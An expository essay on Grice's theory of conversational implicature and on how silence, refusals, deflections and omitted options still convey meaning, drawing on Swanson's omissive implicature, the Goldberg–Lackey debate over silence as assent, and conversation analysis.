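# Conversational implicature and why declining to answer still communicates

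## What an implicature is, and four ways of not answering

A conversational implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which hearers can work out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating with them. The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) set out the idea in lectures at Harvard in 1967, and it has since become one of the main subjects of pragmatics, the study of how people use sentences in particular contexts. In the first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies, "I have to work." Her sentence does not mention the party, yet Alan will take her to mean that she is not going. If Barb does have to work but plans to go to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying to him.

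Barb answered the question indirectly, but people also draw conclusions when someone doesn't answer. Suppose someone about to change teams asks a colleague, "Is the new manager any good?" The colleague might say nothing. She might say "I'd rather not say" or "The office is lovely." Or she might say only that the manager is punctual, tells good jokes and never forgets a birthday.

The four replies are different kinds of non-answer. Silence is the absence of any words where the question called for some. A refusal is an explicit statement that one will not or cannot answer, so it at least shows that the colleague heard the question. The remark about the office is a deflection, a reply given in place of an answer. The list of virtues contains a conspicuous omission, something the hearer expected to find in the reply but didn't. The list also leaves out the manager's height, but that omission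 isn't conspicuous because nobody expected height to be mentioned. These categories can overlap, since a long enough list of irrelevant virtues is also a deflection.

Klieber (2024), in *Silencing Conversational Silences*, similarly distinguishes literal silence from being silent about something while talking, as when a vice-chancellor gives a whole speech on a diversity policy and never mentions race. She also reserves the term "conversational silence" for silence meant to communicate something. This excludes the pause of a person who is distracted or sipping coffee, though the two can look the same to the asker.

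### The Cooperative Principle and its maxims

Why should any of these replies tell the asker something about the manager? The usual explanation starts from Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*. Grice observed that people who talk to each other normally accept some shared purpose or direction, however vague, and that at each stage this makes some remarks suitable and others not. His Cooperative Principle is the assumption that speakers contribute what the conversation requires at each stage. Under it he placed four groups of more specific rules, which he called maxims, and he compared each with what one person expects of another when they work together on a practical job:

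- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more (Grice had doubts about the second half). Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, rather than two or six.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- Relation: be relevant. A cook who is still mixing the ingredients has no use for an oven cloth, though she may want one later.
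- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. A helper should make it plain what he is contributing and get on with it.

Grice had what he called a dull explanation of why hearers presume that speakers follow these maxims. People do in fact behave this way, they learned to as children, and breaking the habit would take effort. He wanted a better explanation, and suggested that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information has reason to take part in conversations that broadly follow the maxims. He admitted he was not sure he could establish this.

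Critics have questioned whether hearers must presume that speakers are cooperating. People often talk when their aims conflict, and an interrogator would be foolish to presume that of a prisoner. Yet implicatures still arise in such settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery and replies, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." He implicates that he was not in the bank, and he may be trying to deceive everyone in the room. A defender of Grice can reply that the deception works only if listeners treat the remark as an answer, and so presume a kind of cooperation even if there is none. That seems right for this case, but it weakens the cooperative principle a good deal, because hearers then need to presume only that the remark has a point that bears on the question, not that the speaker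 has goodwill.

All four of the colleague's replies fail to satisfy the first maxim of Quantity, because the asker wanted an assessment and did not get one. "The office is lovely" also fails to satisfy the maxim of Relation. Grice distinguished four ways of failing to satisfy a maxim. A speaker can break it quietly, and so mislead, or be unable to satisfy it without breaking another. A speaker can also flout it so openly that the hearer has to look for a reason. Finally, a speaker can "opt out" by openly declining to cooperate in the way the maxim requires, as in "I cannot say more", so refusals raise a separate puzzle.

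### Deriving an implicature, and cancelling one

In Grice's simplest example, a driver, A, is standing beside a car that will not move when B walks up. A says, "I am out of petrol", and B says, "There is a garage round the corner." (A garage, in the British usage of the time, sells fuel.) B has not said that the garage is open or has any petrol. A will still set off round the corner with some confidence, and the following reasoning would justify this.

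1. B has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. A has no reason to think that B is not cooperating.
3. B's remark would be irrelevant to a stranded driver unless B thought that the garage was open and had petrol to sell, or at least that it might be.
4. B knows that A can see this.
5. B has done nothing to stop A from thinking it.
6. So B intends A to think that the garage is, or may be, open, or is at least willing to let A think so. That is the implicature.

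Hardly anybody goes through these steps consciously. Grice required only that such an argument be available, even when the hearer grasps the point at once. He condensed the requirement into three conditions: the hearer presumes that the speaker is cooperating, the hearer can keep that presumption only by supposing that the speaker believes the unstated thing, and the speaker thinks the hearer can work this out. In step 6, the speaker need only be willing to let the hearer draw the conclusion, which is much weaker than wanting them to draw it. People who avoid questions are often willing to let others draw a conclusion in this weaker sense.

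Because the implicature rests on a presumption, the speaker can remove it. On a Sunday, B might say, "There is a garage round the corner, but it's shut on Sundays." This is unhelpful but consistent, whereas "There is a garage round the corner, but there's no garage round the corner" is a contradiction. Philosophers call this cancellation, and they commonly use it as a sign that a conclusion was implicated rather than said. Context can also cancel an implicature. If everyone in the room knows that the colleague started work yesterday, her list of the manager's virtues implicates nothing about competence, because she can't yet judge it.

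Grice's best-known example of an omission follows the same pattern. A teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter praises only the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The reader reasons that the teacher is willing to cooperate, since he wrote the letter, and must know more about the pupil, since he taught him. The teacher also knows that the reader wants more information. So he must want to convey something he is reluctant to write down, which is that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

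How a hearer interprets an incomplete answer depends largely on the competence assumption, the assumption that the speaker knows the full answer. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one wants to visit a friend there. She asks, "Where does C live?" and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." She wanted a more specific answer, but she will conclude that he does not know the town, not that he is hiding it. When the colleague leaves competence off the list, the asker has to decide whether the colleague has a low opinion, like the teacher, or does not know, like the traveller.

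The reasoning often fails to single out one conclusion. Grice conceded that where several explanations would each restore the presumption of cooperation, the implicature is only that one or another of them is true, and the list may be open-ended. His critics add that the same steps, applied mechanically, produce implicatures that nobody observes. "Some athletes smoke" commonly implicates that not all athletes smoke, but it does not implicate that "several athletes smoke" is false, although "several" would also have been more informative than "some". The colleague's list raises the same problem. She called the manager neither brilliant nor adequate, and the maxims alone do not settle which of these she is denying. The asker settles it, if at all, from what people usually say about managers and from what she knows of this colleague. The theory is therefore weak at predicting what people convey,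 but better at describing what hearers can justify to themselves afterwards.

### What it means for a non-answer to carry a message

The claim that a non-answer carries a message may be about what the speaker intends, what the hearer is entitled to conclude, or what the facts indicate.

The claim about intentions concerns speaker meaning, which is what a speaker intends the hearer to recognise as intended. The idea comes from Grice's *Meaning* (1957). On this account, to mean something, a person must intend to produce a belief in an audience, and must intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene to make the detective suspect that man does not mean anything by it in this sense, because the plan works only if the detective does not see the intention. Grice also compared showing Mr X a photograph of Mr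 Y being too familiar with Mrs X with showing him a drawing of it. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something. So a person who shows him the drawing means something by it, and one who shows him the photograph does not.

The same distinction applies to silence. If the colleague holds the asker's eye and says nothing, expecting the asker to see that the silence is deliberate, she may well mean that the manager is no good. If she is silent because the question caught her off guard and she wishes the asker would drop it, she means nothing by it, though the asker may learn just as much.

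A claim about what a hearer is entitled to infer concerns implicature, which can differ from speaker meaning. Saul (2002), in *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated*, showed this with variations on Grice's reference letter. In one, the referee thinks Fred is a poor philosopher and a thief, and writes only that he types well, trusting a philosophy department to take the hint. Unknown to the referee, Fred has applied for a job as a typist. The letter contains what this employer needs to know, so no reader has to suppose anything further. The referee meant that Fred should not be hired, but did not implicate it. In another, the referee admires Felix's philosophy but believes he is applying to be a typist, and praises his typing. The letter goes to a philosophy committee, which concludes that Felix must be a bad philosopher. The referee neither meant nor implicated this.

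Saul's case of Roland is the closest to everyday evasion. The referee likes Roland, thinks him a terrible philosopher, and writes a long letter full of facts and free of praise. A careful committee could work out the referee's low opinion, but the referee hopes this one will be in too much of a hurry. Grice's three conditions all hold, so Saul concludes that there may be implicatures the speaker does not mean, though she grants that Grice's texts can be read otherwise. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing letters in the age of Grice*, disagrees, holding that a conclusion the speaker did not intend should not count as an implicature, even if the hearer draws it. The dispute is partly about a technical word, but it also has a practical side. If implicatures need not be meant, a colleague who left competence off the list cannot disown the conclusion just by saying she hoped nobody would notice.

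Silence is also a difficulty because Grice defined implicature as something a person does by saying, or making as if to say, something else, so strictly a person who says nothing implicates nothing. Klieber adds "or by remaining silent" to the definition and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. The philosopher Eric Swanson instead proposes a separate notion, omissive implicature, for what people convey by not saying a particular thing. In Klieber's example, a man eats his friend's cookie without asking, and the next day he asks whether she is still upset. She says nothing, and he replies, "Okay, I see you are." Extending the definition looks reasonable, since he reasons in the same way as the stranded driver, but unlike the driver he has no sentence to work from, only his own question and what he knows of her.

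Some philosophers want a general rule to fill that gap. Sanford Goldberg argues that, unless special conditions apply, people are entitled to assume that someone who stays silent does not reject what another person has just said. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, replies with counterexamples and argues that no universal rule of this kind can explain silence. She discusses a television scene elsewhere that shows the difficulty. A young man tells his father that he and his girlfriend are thinking of a trip to Toronto, the father says nothing, and the son mumbles that they are not going.

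The remaining possibility is that the non-answer is simply evidence, meaning any fact that should change a hearer's beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it to. In 1957, Grice contrasted what people mean by their utterances with the way spots mean measles, where nobody means anything by the spots. He noted that one cannot say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles." Evidence, as the term is used here, doesn't have to guarantee its conclusion. A colleague's awkward pause can make it more likely that the manager is bad, even if the manager turns out to be excellent.

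Whether a non-answer can carry no message therefore depends on which of these is meant. Non-answers without speaker meaning are common, as when a colleague did not hear the question. Whether there is an implicature depends on what the asker may presume about the colleague's cooperation and knowledge. It is much harder for a non-answer to provide no evidence, because the colleague would have to be equally likely to give it whatever they thought of the manager.

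## Why a refusal communicates even when the speaker opts out

Suppose the colleague answers the question about the new manager with "I'd rather not say." The asker will probably think a little worse of the manager, and may feel that the colleague has effectively told them something. Yet on a plain reading of Grice's 1975 paper, a person who opts out this way should implicate nothing.

This result follows from two of Grice's claims. First, he concluded that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause that states or implies that he has opted out, because implicatures depend on the presumption that the speaker is cooperating. "Some of the manager's decisions have been good" would normally implicate that not all of them have. If the speaker adds "and my lips are sealed about the others", the implicature should disappear. Second, Grice held that an implicature is carried by "the saying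 of what is said", and silence involves no saying.

Neither result matches what listeners do. When the colleague refuses to discuss the other decisions, few listeners will assume that those were good too.

### How Grice kept opting out apart from flouting

Grice allowed that a speaker can opt out by saying, indicating or letting it become plain that he is unwilling to cooperate in the way a maxim requires, so a pointed silence could count. The colleague could also fail the first maxim of Quantity in any of the other three ways Grice listed. She violates it if she quietly leaves out that two earlier employers sacked the manager. She faces a clash if a fuller answer would go beyond her evidence. She flouts it if she replies, in a meaningful tone, that the manager is extremely punctual, and the asker then has to work out what she could be conveying that would make this a cooperative reply. If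 she says that her lips are sealed, the asker does not have to do this, because Grice counted a failure as flouting only when the speaker is not opting out.

Grice makes the same check in his worked examples. When a traveller learns only that a friend lives somewhere in the South of France, Grice notes that there is no reason to suppose the speaker is opting out. He is firmer about the reference letter, arguing that the teacher can't be opting out because "if he wished to be uncooperative, why write at all?" This is a good argument about letters, since the teacher could have sent nothing, but a poor one about conversation, where the asker is standing in front of the colleague and her reply shows little about her willingness to help. Even with letters, what the reader concludes about the pupil seems to depend on this check less than Grice needed. If the teacher had written back "I would prefer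 not to provide a reference", he would plainly have opted out, and the philosophy department would have drawn much the same conclusion.

A defender of Grice has a partial reply here, because his description of opting out is loose. He wrote that the speaker opts out of both the maxim and the Cooperative Principle, but he explained this as unwillingness to cooperate in the way the maxim requires, which is a weaker claim. Someone who says "I'd rather not say" withholds information, but she answers promptly, truthfully and on the subject, and she saves the asker from waiting for more. If she is still cooperating to that extent, her refusal counts as saying something and can carry its own implicature. The asker would expect a colleague who had never met the manager to say so, since that would be more informative and she would have no reason to hold it back. So by refusing, she implicates that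 she has an opinion. This supports the competence assumption, but it leaves open whether the opinion is good or bad.

Colonna Dahlman (2021), in *The non-saying of what should have been said*, amends Grice's account of what carries an implicature. She argues that when a speaker flouts a maxim, saying something carries the implicature only in combination with not saying what would have been normal in that context. Where the speaker violates no maxim, as with the garage round the corner, the saying carries the implicature alone. She concludes that the two situations require people to know different things, and that an implicature is more closely tied to the assertion behind it when there is no violation. The reference letter makes this plausible. The sentence about the pupil's English would be harmless in a longer letter, and a reader who didn't know what such letters normally contain would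 miss the implicature.

If Colonna Dahlman's idea applied to "I'd rather not say", the reply would direct the asker to the assessment that the colleague would normally have given. But she is discussing speakers who flout maxims, and Grice's definition of flouting excludes speakers who opt out. Her account also needs a spoken sentence for what is left unsaid to combine with, so it doesn't explain complete silence.

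### Omissive implicature

In *Omissive Implicature*, Swanson (2016) asks why a speaker manifestly did not say a particular thing, whereas explanations in Grice's style usually address why a speaker said one thing rather than another. He thinks his question is fair because conversation puts people under pressure to contribute. He borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's observation that it is offensive to be stuck in an encounter with nothing to say, so people keep a stock of inoffensive remarks ready to fill gaps. Given this pressure, not saying something is sometimes remarkable.

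His account of how a hearer gets from the omission to a conclusion comes down to four steps:

1. The hearer expects the speaker to say S, for instance "She's very good."
2. The speaker manifestly does not say S.
3. The hearer infers that the speaker lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say S. This is the omissive implicature.
4. The hearer asks why not, and uses what they know of the situation to choose among the possible answers.

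Step 3 is weak on its own, because nearly any rational person who doesn't say something lacked sufficient reason to say it. The speaker may know that S is true but have stronger reasons not to say it, such as politeness, professional duty or fear. Most of what a hearer learns comes from step 4.

One of Swanson's examples shows how much a listener can infer from that step. A nurse walks into a waiting room and tells a patient, "You can come in now." The nurse could have been more informative by saying either "You have to come in now" or "You can come in now, but you don't have to." The patient can rule out ignorance, because the nurse obviously knows which is true. Politeness explains why the nurse avoided "have to", which would sound pushy or even condescending in many American waiting rooms, but it doesn't explain why the nurse left out "but you don't have to". The likeliest reason is that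 it is false, so the patient understands that they have to come in.

The same form of words can lead to the opposite conclusion. "Prayer is permitted here" normally conveys that prayer is not required. The speaker has again left two stronger sentences unsaid, "Prayer is required here" and "Prayer is optional here". A hearer can't consistently take both to be false, because permitted prayer must be either required or optional. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Swanson thinks hearers solve it case by case. Someone who wanted to convey that prayer was required would generally do best to say so, whereas "not required" is useful and unsurprising enough to leave to implicature. He doubts that any exceptionless rule covers both the prayer sign and the nurse, and accepts explanations that work as rules of thumb.

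This explains the refusal better than anything in Grice's text. If the colleague thought well of the manager, little would stop her from saying so. If she thought badly of the manager, she might keep quiet for several reasons, including good manners, loyalty and the chance that the manager would hear about it. Like the patient, the asker can easily explain the missing criticism but not the missing praise, and concludes that the manager is not much good. The conclusion doesn't follow when both omissions are equally easy to explain, as when the company forbids staff to discuss managers at all.

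Opting out does not block this reasoning, because the asker need only presume that the colleague has reasons for what she does, not that she is cooperating. "I'd rather not say" comes close to stating step 3, so the asker can go straight to asking why. Swanson thinks his approach suits Grice's wider aim of treating talk as purposive, rational behaviour. He grants that it may not fit exactly what Grice wrote, because Grice had hearers start from the conventional meaning of some expression, and an omission generally has none.

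Requiring so little risks counting mere evidence as implicature. Observers often work out why people act without anyone implicating anything. If the asker sees the colleague cross the corridor to avoid the manager, they may reach the same conclusion by similar reasoning. Swanson accepts that people can implicate things by accident, without aiming at mutual recognition of intentions. For Bianchi and others who think that speakers must intend what they implicate, much of what he describes is only evidence. His requirement that the speaker be expected to say S excludes the corridor case, but it does not show that the colleague was communicating.

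### A spokesperson who was "unable to tell you"

Swanson's closest example to a refusal comes from Douglas Blackmon's history of forced convict labour in Alabama in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. An interviewer pressed a U.S. Steel Corporation spokesperson about whether convicts were buried at a certain site. He answered "quite possibly", then added, "But I am unable to tell you that there are." Swanson takes him to have conveyed that there must be convicts there. The spokesperson's job explains why he did not say so, since that would have admitted the company's liability, but not why he never added the natural hedge that there might not be any. Swanson's explanation is that the circumstantial evidence was overwhelming and the spokesperson didn't believe there was any such doubt. By leaving the conclusion unstated, he could concede it to the interviewer and still deny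 it later if necessary.

This is persuasive if the hearer trusts the spokesperson to weigh the evidence as any decent person would, which is how Swanson reads him. A hearer who thinks he was stalling can explain the missing hedge in other ways: he may have been in a hurry to close the subject, or realised that "there might not be" would sound callous. The words "unable to tell you" don't settle the matter, because a person can use them either to concede a point or to avoid conceding it.

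Swanson also argues that omissions can accumulate. He takes up a complaint by the philosopher Charles Mills, who asked where Kant's book on the personhood of Black people was, or Locke's letter about the treatment of American Indians. Kant's failure to write such a book in any particular year would have surprised no one, but according to Swanson, the omission over a career conveys that the subject mattered less than the ones Kant did write about. This still depends on what people expect a writer to cover, so Georg Cantor, who worked on set theory, implicated nothing about the period after the American Civil War by ignoring it. Omissions can also accumulate in conversation. A colleague who chats about the office every day for a year and never praises the manager may convey a low opinion of the manager without ever refusing a question.

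### When there are too many possible reasons

A hearer who asks why something was left unsaid often finds several adequate explanations. Swanson's example is the Nazi leadership, which, as Hannah Arendt noted, never apologised for the "excesses" of its lower ranks. Where people expected an apology, its absence conveyed that the leaders lacked sufficient reason to give one. They may have thought that they had done nothing wrong, that apologising was weak, that public opinion should not move them, or that the victims deserved no sympathy. Hearers had no obvious grounds for choosing among these explanations.

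By Grice's rule for such cases, the leaders implicated only the disjunction of these explanations. Swanson objects that this leaves out much of what they conveyed. By choosing not to explain themselves when they easily could have, they showed that they considered themselves above explaining as well as apologising. He calls this a sort of power play. The message that they need not explain is not one of the explanations and doesn't follow from their disjunction.

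The objection seems right, but a defender of Grice could accept it without giving up much. The leaders omitted both an apology and an explanation, and the hearer can ask about each omission separately. Swanson himself describes the extra content as a further omissive implicature, that the speaker lacked sufficient reason to be clear, and he calls Grice's treatment incomplete rather than mistaken. What "I'd rather not say" conveys depends on who says it and how. A colleague who says it uncomfortably leaves the asker with several possible reasons. A chief executive who says it cheerfully to a reporter also conveys that she owes the reporter no explanation.

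### Why coercion blocks the step from silence to consent

Fear is often a possible reason for silence. Swanson discusses a case from the philosopher Ishani Maitra, in which an older white man on a crowded subway car shouts racist abuse at an Arab woman. Conversations stop and many passengers turn to look, but nobody intervenes. They may agree with him, think he is entitled to speak, or be afraid. Each passenger conveys that something is keeping them from objecting, but nobody can tell what it is or whether it amounts to coercion.

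The silence can then reinforce itself. Each passenger reasons that if it were safe to object, or if others would lend support, somebody would probably have spoken by now. The longer the abuse goes on, the more reason there is to object, so the continuing silence looks like increasingly strong evidence of danger or agreement. Swanson compares this to a table of diners who would all like hot sauce. Nobody wants to send the waiter on a special trip, so they all stay quiet, and soon everyone assumes that nobody wants any. In the subway car, passengers who were not threatened at first may end up coerced by one another's silence.

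The slogan "silence is consent" is therefore a reasonable warning that keeping quiet may amount to going along, but only when people can safely object. Swanson uses Grice's definition of implicature to show why the slogan fails under coercion. A hearer may attribute an implicature only if making sense of what the speaker did requires supposing that the speaker believes the unstated thing. If someone is coerced into silence during a sexual encounter, the coercion is enough to explain the silence, so the hearer doesn't need to suppose that the person consents. The hearer can conclude only that the person lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say yes or no. Similarly, so many social pressures discourage people from reporting rape that nobody may conclude from a person's silence that it didn't happen.

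This argument requires only that coercion be a possibility the hearer should take seriously, not that anyone prove it. Swanson declines to say exactly when that is, but his argument depends on the answer, because a determined sceptic could find some pressure behind almost any silence. He adds that if coercion is common enough in some area of life, nobody there can convey consent by silence, even if they want to, because hearers can never dismiss the possibility of coercion. Following the philosopher Miranda Fricker, he suggests that hearers in this position should pay attention to what goes unsaid and sometimes reserve judgement.

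Whether coercion undermines an inference from a non-answer depends on which remarks the pressure would have prevented. Fear of the manager would stop the colleague from criticising her but would hardly discourage praise. If the colleague says "I'd rather not say" while the manager is within earshot, the threat makes the refusal look worse for the manager, since praise would have been the safe reply.

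### Silence as assent

Whether silence counts as assent when nobody is under threat is a separate dispute. Goldberg argues in *Assertion, Silence, and the norms of public reaction* that we are entitled by default to assume that a silent hearer has not rejected the speaker's claim. Klieber reconstructs the argument from a later book by Goldberg. Conversation is a joint activity, and a person who silently rejects a claim leaves the others with a false picture of everyone's views. Competent speakers know this, so they are entitled to expect each other to signal disagreement. Goldberg regards silent rejection as a kind of negligence because it risks misleading people about the silent person's view and perhaps about the claim itself.

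He also offers stronger versions. In one, people are entitled to assume that a silent person accepts the claim. In another, which applies to conversations meant to exchange reliable information, they are entitled to assume that the person believes it. In support, he cites proverbs in ten languages that equate silence with assent, and organisations that adopt a proposal if nobody objects. People lose this entitlement if the exchange is not really a cooperative conversation, as when a stranger on a train won't stop talking, or if something else explains the silence better, such as a trivial subject or the trouble that objecting would cause.

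Goldberg does not claim that the silent person means anything by the silence. Klieber reports that Goldberg compares silence to the handkerchief left at a murder scene, because the silent person usually lacks the intention that speaker meaning requires. The silent person is responsible for the misunderstanding because they know how others will take the silence.

Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, argues that Goldberg has mistaken an ideal for the normal case. People who object too often stop being taken seriously, so they choose when to object. Parents keep quiet with teenagers for fear that their children will stop listening, and colleagues choose which points to contest at department meetings. Prisoners and students have less standing to object than guards and teachers do. Shyness and culture also affect whether people speak up. Lackey cites the anthropologist Takie Sugiyama Lebra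 on Japan, where a wife's silence during her husband's affair might express modesty, patience, resentment, defiance or all of these. Many people are also silent because they are tired or worried about a sick relative. Lackey admits that she often can't tell when members of her own family are preoccupied.

Lackey's objection depends on the reasons for silence being both varied and usually hidden from the other people present. Goldberg can classify each reason as a circumstance that defeats the entitlement to take silence as agreement, but Lackey replies that defeating conditions should be unusual, and these are not. Goldberg's answer, as Klieber records it, is that many philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it, and that entitlement survives although many things can defeat it. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it assumes that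 silent people mostly agree, as people who tell others things are mostly sincere. That is an empirical matter, and proverbs are poor evidence for it. Klieber points to research on Setswana, spoken in southern Africa, whose proverbs connect silence with assent in some contexts and dissent in others. She also cites experiments in which brief silences in group conversation made people feel rejected, which would be unlikely if they took silence for agreement.

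In Klieber's counterexamples, nothing defeats the entitlement, yet the silence still conveys dissent. In one, a daughter announces at dinner that she and her boyfriend are going to marry, and her father looks at them for an uncomfortably long time without a word. In another, a man says that he and his partner will work things out because they love each other, and she looks at him and says nothing. In both cases, speaking would have been easy enough and the matter was not trivial. Klieber based the dinner on her own family. Her grandfather said nothing when her parents announced their engagement. Her parents never married, and her mother gives his reaction as a crucial reason.

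Goldberg's rule covers silence after an assertion, so it hardly applies to a refusal to answer a question. Someone who asks "Is the new manager any good?" hasn't asserted anything that the colleague could accept. If the asker instead says "The new manager is hopeless" and the colleague stays quiet, she may seem to agree. "I'd rather not say" gives the public sign that the rule requires, so nobody is then entitled to assume that she agrees, although she hasn't disagreed either. The refusal also removes some of the uncertainty that Lackey describes, because the colleague has clearly heard the remark and isn't lost in thought, but it doesn't reveal her reasons.

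### Whether silence can be an act of communication

Grice once came close to this question. In one of his examples, a guest at a genteel tea party calls Mrs X an old bag, there is "a moment of appalled silence", and another guest remarks on the weather. Grice explains what the remark implicates but does not explain the silence, an omission Swanson calls tantalising.

Klieber, who extended Grice's definition to cover silent people, has to show that a silent person can still be cooperating. In the television scene about the trip to Toronto, she argues that the father's silence is a contribution the others can use, so he is not opting out. The conversation could easily go on to what his son might do at home instead. She allows that someone could, in principle, communicate by opting out, but says the father isn't doing so.

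Whether the conversation can continue is not a reliable test, because people also build on things that nobody meant to convey. If the father had been too angry to speak, his son might have cancelled the trip just the same. The father's silence is an implicature, if it is one, because he wants his son to understand him and expects him to. Klieber says this too, but the son has to infer that intention from what he knows of his father. A spoken refusal is easier for her account to explain, because the colleague has said something and the original definition already covers that. The remaining question is whether the colleague wants the asker to work out the rest. If the asker says "As bad as that?" and she shrugs, she probably does. According to Klieber's doctoral thesis, *Your Silence Speaks Volumes*, silence can also let people deny what they implicated, sometimes by design and sometimes by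 luck. The colleague can always deny the reason for her refusal, though not the refusal itself.

Tanesini (2017), in *Eloquent Silences*, gives a different explanation that does not depend on cooperation. She argues that some silences are illocutions, which are acts such as promising, protesting or refusing that a person can often perform by saying that they are doing so. A political dissident who stays silent when an interrogator demands names is refusing. Pupils who meet a teacher's question with a sullen silence are also refusing, and they intend the teacher to see that they are challenging his authority. Tanesini counts refusing to enter a conversation and announcing that one is leaving it among the main uses of silence. Such silences may flout the Cooperative Principle or opt out of it, and she argues that they usually signal a problem with the exchange rather than agreement.

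On this view, opting out is not puzzling, since the speaker communicates that she is opting out. A silent refusal also differs from silences that are only evidence, such as a long hesitation that shows indecision or pain. A hesitation can become communicative if the person holds it so that others will see they are still thinking.

Tanesini grants that many eloquent silences don't count as speaker meaning in Grice's strict sense. She compares them to Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod wants Salome to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants her to believe it, but she can rely on her own eyes, so he lets her know it without telling her. The colleague who says "I'd rather not say" does tell the asker that she is refusing. If she also thinks badly of the manager, she may be letting the asker know that much as Herod does, or she may hope the asker won't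 think about it too hard.

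## What readers infer from an option that is missing

At any point in a conversation almost everything goes unsaid, and a hearer can ask why something was left out only after noticing that it was. In *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968), the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff used a concept he called conditional relevance to identify rigorously the few absences that people notice. A second item is conditionally relevant on a first if the first leads people to expect the second, to hear it as a response when it comes, and to notice when it doesn't. Answers are conditionally relevant on questions. If someone asks a colleague "Is the new manager any good?" and she says nothing, she hasn't answered the question or mentioned football, but only the answer is what Schegloff called "officially absent".

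Schegloff studied about 500 phone calls to and from the police. In all but one, the person who answered spoke first. In the exception, someone at the American Red Cross picked up, a second passed, and the police officer who had called said "Hello." Schegloff treated a ringing phone as a summons, which calls for an immediate reply and gives a caller who gets none grounds to summon again. Two people reading in the same room would not notice a second of silence, but after a summons it was enough to make the officer speak out of turn.

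Questions allow more delay, because a person can answer one after a long pause or after other talk. In one of Schegloff's examples, someone asks, "Have you seen Jim yet?", and the other person says, "Oh is he in town?", before eventually answering no. An asker may need a while to tell whether an answer is missing or only late.

Conditional relevance explains why people notice a missing answer better than why they notice an incomplete one. Someone who asks for a list and gets one has an answer, even if the list leaves something out. Readers notice a missing item only if they expected that particular item, usually because of what they already know.

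### From "not mentioned" to "does not qualify"

Suppose a patient with a painful shoulder has read about four treatments: physiotherapy, painkillers, steroid injections and surgery. She asks a health helpline what the treatments are, and the adviser replies, "Physiotherapy, painkillers or a steroid injection." She will probably conclude that surgery is not a treatment for her problem. Linguists call this an exhaustive reading, because the hearer assumes the list is complete. The adviser can cancel this inference by adding "Oh, and surgery."

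The patient's reasoning, spelled out, has six steps:

1. She asked for the treatments, so any treatment would belong in the answer.
2. The adviser could have added "or surgery", which would have told her more at almost no cost.
3. If he believed that surgery was a treatment, he would have added it.
4. So he does not believe that surgery is a treatment.
5. He knows whether it is.
6. So he believes that surgery is not a treatment, and he is right.

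Step 4 shows only that the adviser doesn't believe surgery is a treatment for this problem, which is also true of an adviser with no opinion about surgery. Let *p* be "surgery is a treatment for this problem" and B*p* be "the adviser believes *p*". Step 4 gives ¬B*p*, but the patient wants to infer B¬*p*, that the adviser believes surgery is not a treatment. The competence assumption in step 5 allows this inference. It implies that he believes either *p* or ¬*p* (B*p* ∨ B¬*p*), and since step 4 rules out B*p*, B¬*p* follows.

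When a speaker doesn't make a stronger statement, hearers who doubt that she knows whether it is true infer only that she doesn't know, not that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred asks Gina, "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", and she replies, "Some athletes smoke." That sentence would usually convey that not all of them do, but here it conveys that Gina doesn't know whether all of them do, because Fred asked about her knowledge and she didn't claim to know.

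The patient should also stop at step 4 if the adviser may not know all the treatments. He may be a trainee, or know a lot about physiotherapy and little about surgery. His list then shows only the treatments he knows, which he can make clear by saying "The ones I know about are...". If he doesn't, and she takes him for a specialist, she will follow all six steps and rule out surgery for no good reason.

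The reasoning fails earlier if she asks for "a couple of things I could try". The adviser then has no reason to go on after two or three, so she can conclude nothing about surgery, except perhaps that he wouldn't suggest it first. The same is true if he says "for example" before his list. The problem is harder to spot when the two have different questions in mind. He may think she wants to know what to try before seeing a surgeon. His list is complete for that question, but she mistakes it for a complete answer to hers.

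If the helpline belongs to an insurer that would have to pay for the operation, step 3 fails, because the adviser could believe that surgery works and still leave it out. The patient can still draw Swanson's omissive implicature, that the adviser lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to mention surgery, but that may be because of the cost. She might even infer from the omission that surgery is a serious option, since an insurer has little reason to leave out an operation that nobody would recommend. Doubts about the adviser's motives can therefore reverse her original conclusion, not just weaken it as doubts about his knowledge would.

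### The symmetry problem

In step 2, the patient considered one thing the adviser could have added. He could also have added "but not surgery", which would have told her more too. She might then reason that if he believed surgery was not a treatment, he would have said so. He didn't, so he doesn't believe that. Since he knows whether surgery is a treatment, it must be one. This argument has the same form as the first but reaches the opposite conclusion.

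This is the symmetry problem again, as in Swanson's "Prayer is permitted here". The speaker said neither "required" nor "optional", though one of them must be true, so the hearer could infer that prayer is not required or, by the same reasoning, that it is not optional. These inferences conflict only if the hearer presumes that the speaker knows the rules, since a speaker who doesn't know them may believe neither that prayer is required nor that it is optional. The competence assumption therefore lets hearers reach a definite conclusion, but it also forces them to choose between two incompatible ones.

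One natural solution appeals to brevity. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" could have said "all" or "some but not all". The second phrase is longer, so hearers can attribute its absence to brevity, but they need another explanation for the absence of "all". Swanson thinks linguists overemphasize brevity because they begin with examples like this one. "Optional" is about as short and simple as "required", yet "Prayer is permitted here" normally conveys that prayer is not required.

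He relies instead on the idea that "not required" is more useful to convey, since someone who learns only that prayer isn't optional still has to find out whether it is compulsory or forbidden. Other considerations, such as politeness, can outweigh usefulness. The nurse in the waiting room, for example, was too polite to say "You have to come in now." He also gives the example "You could use a shower", which few people would hear as a neutral remark about one of their options.

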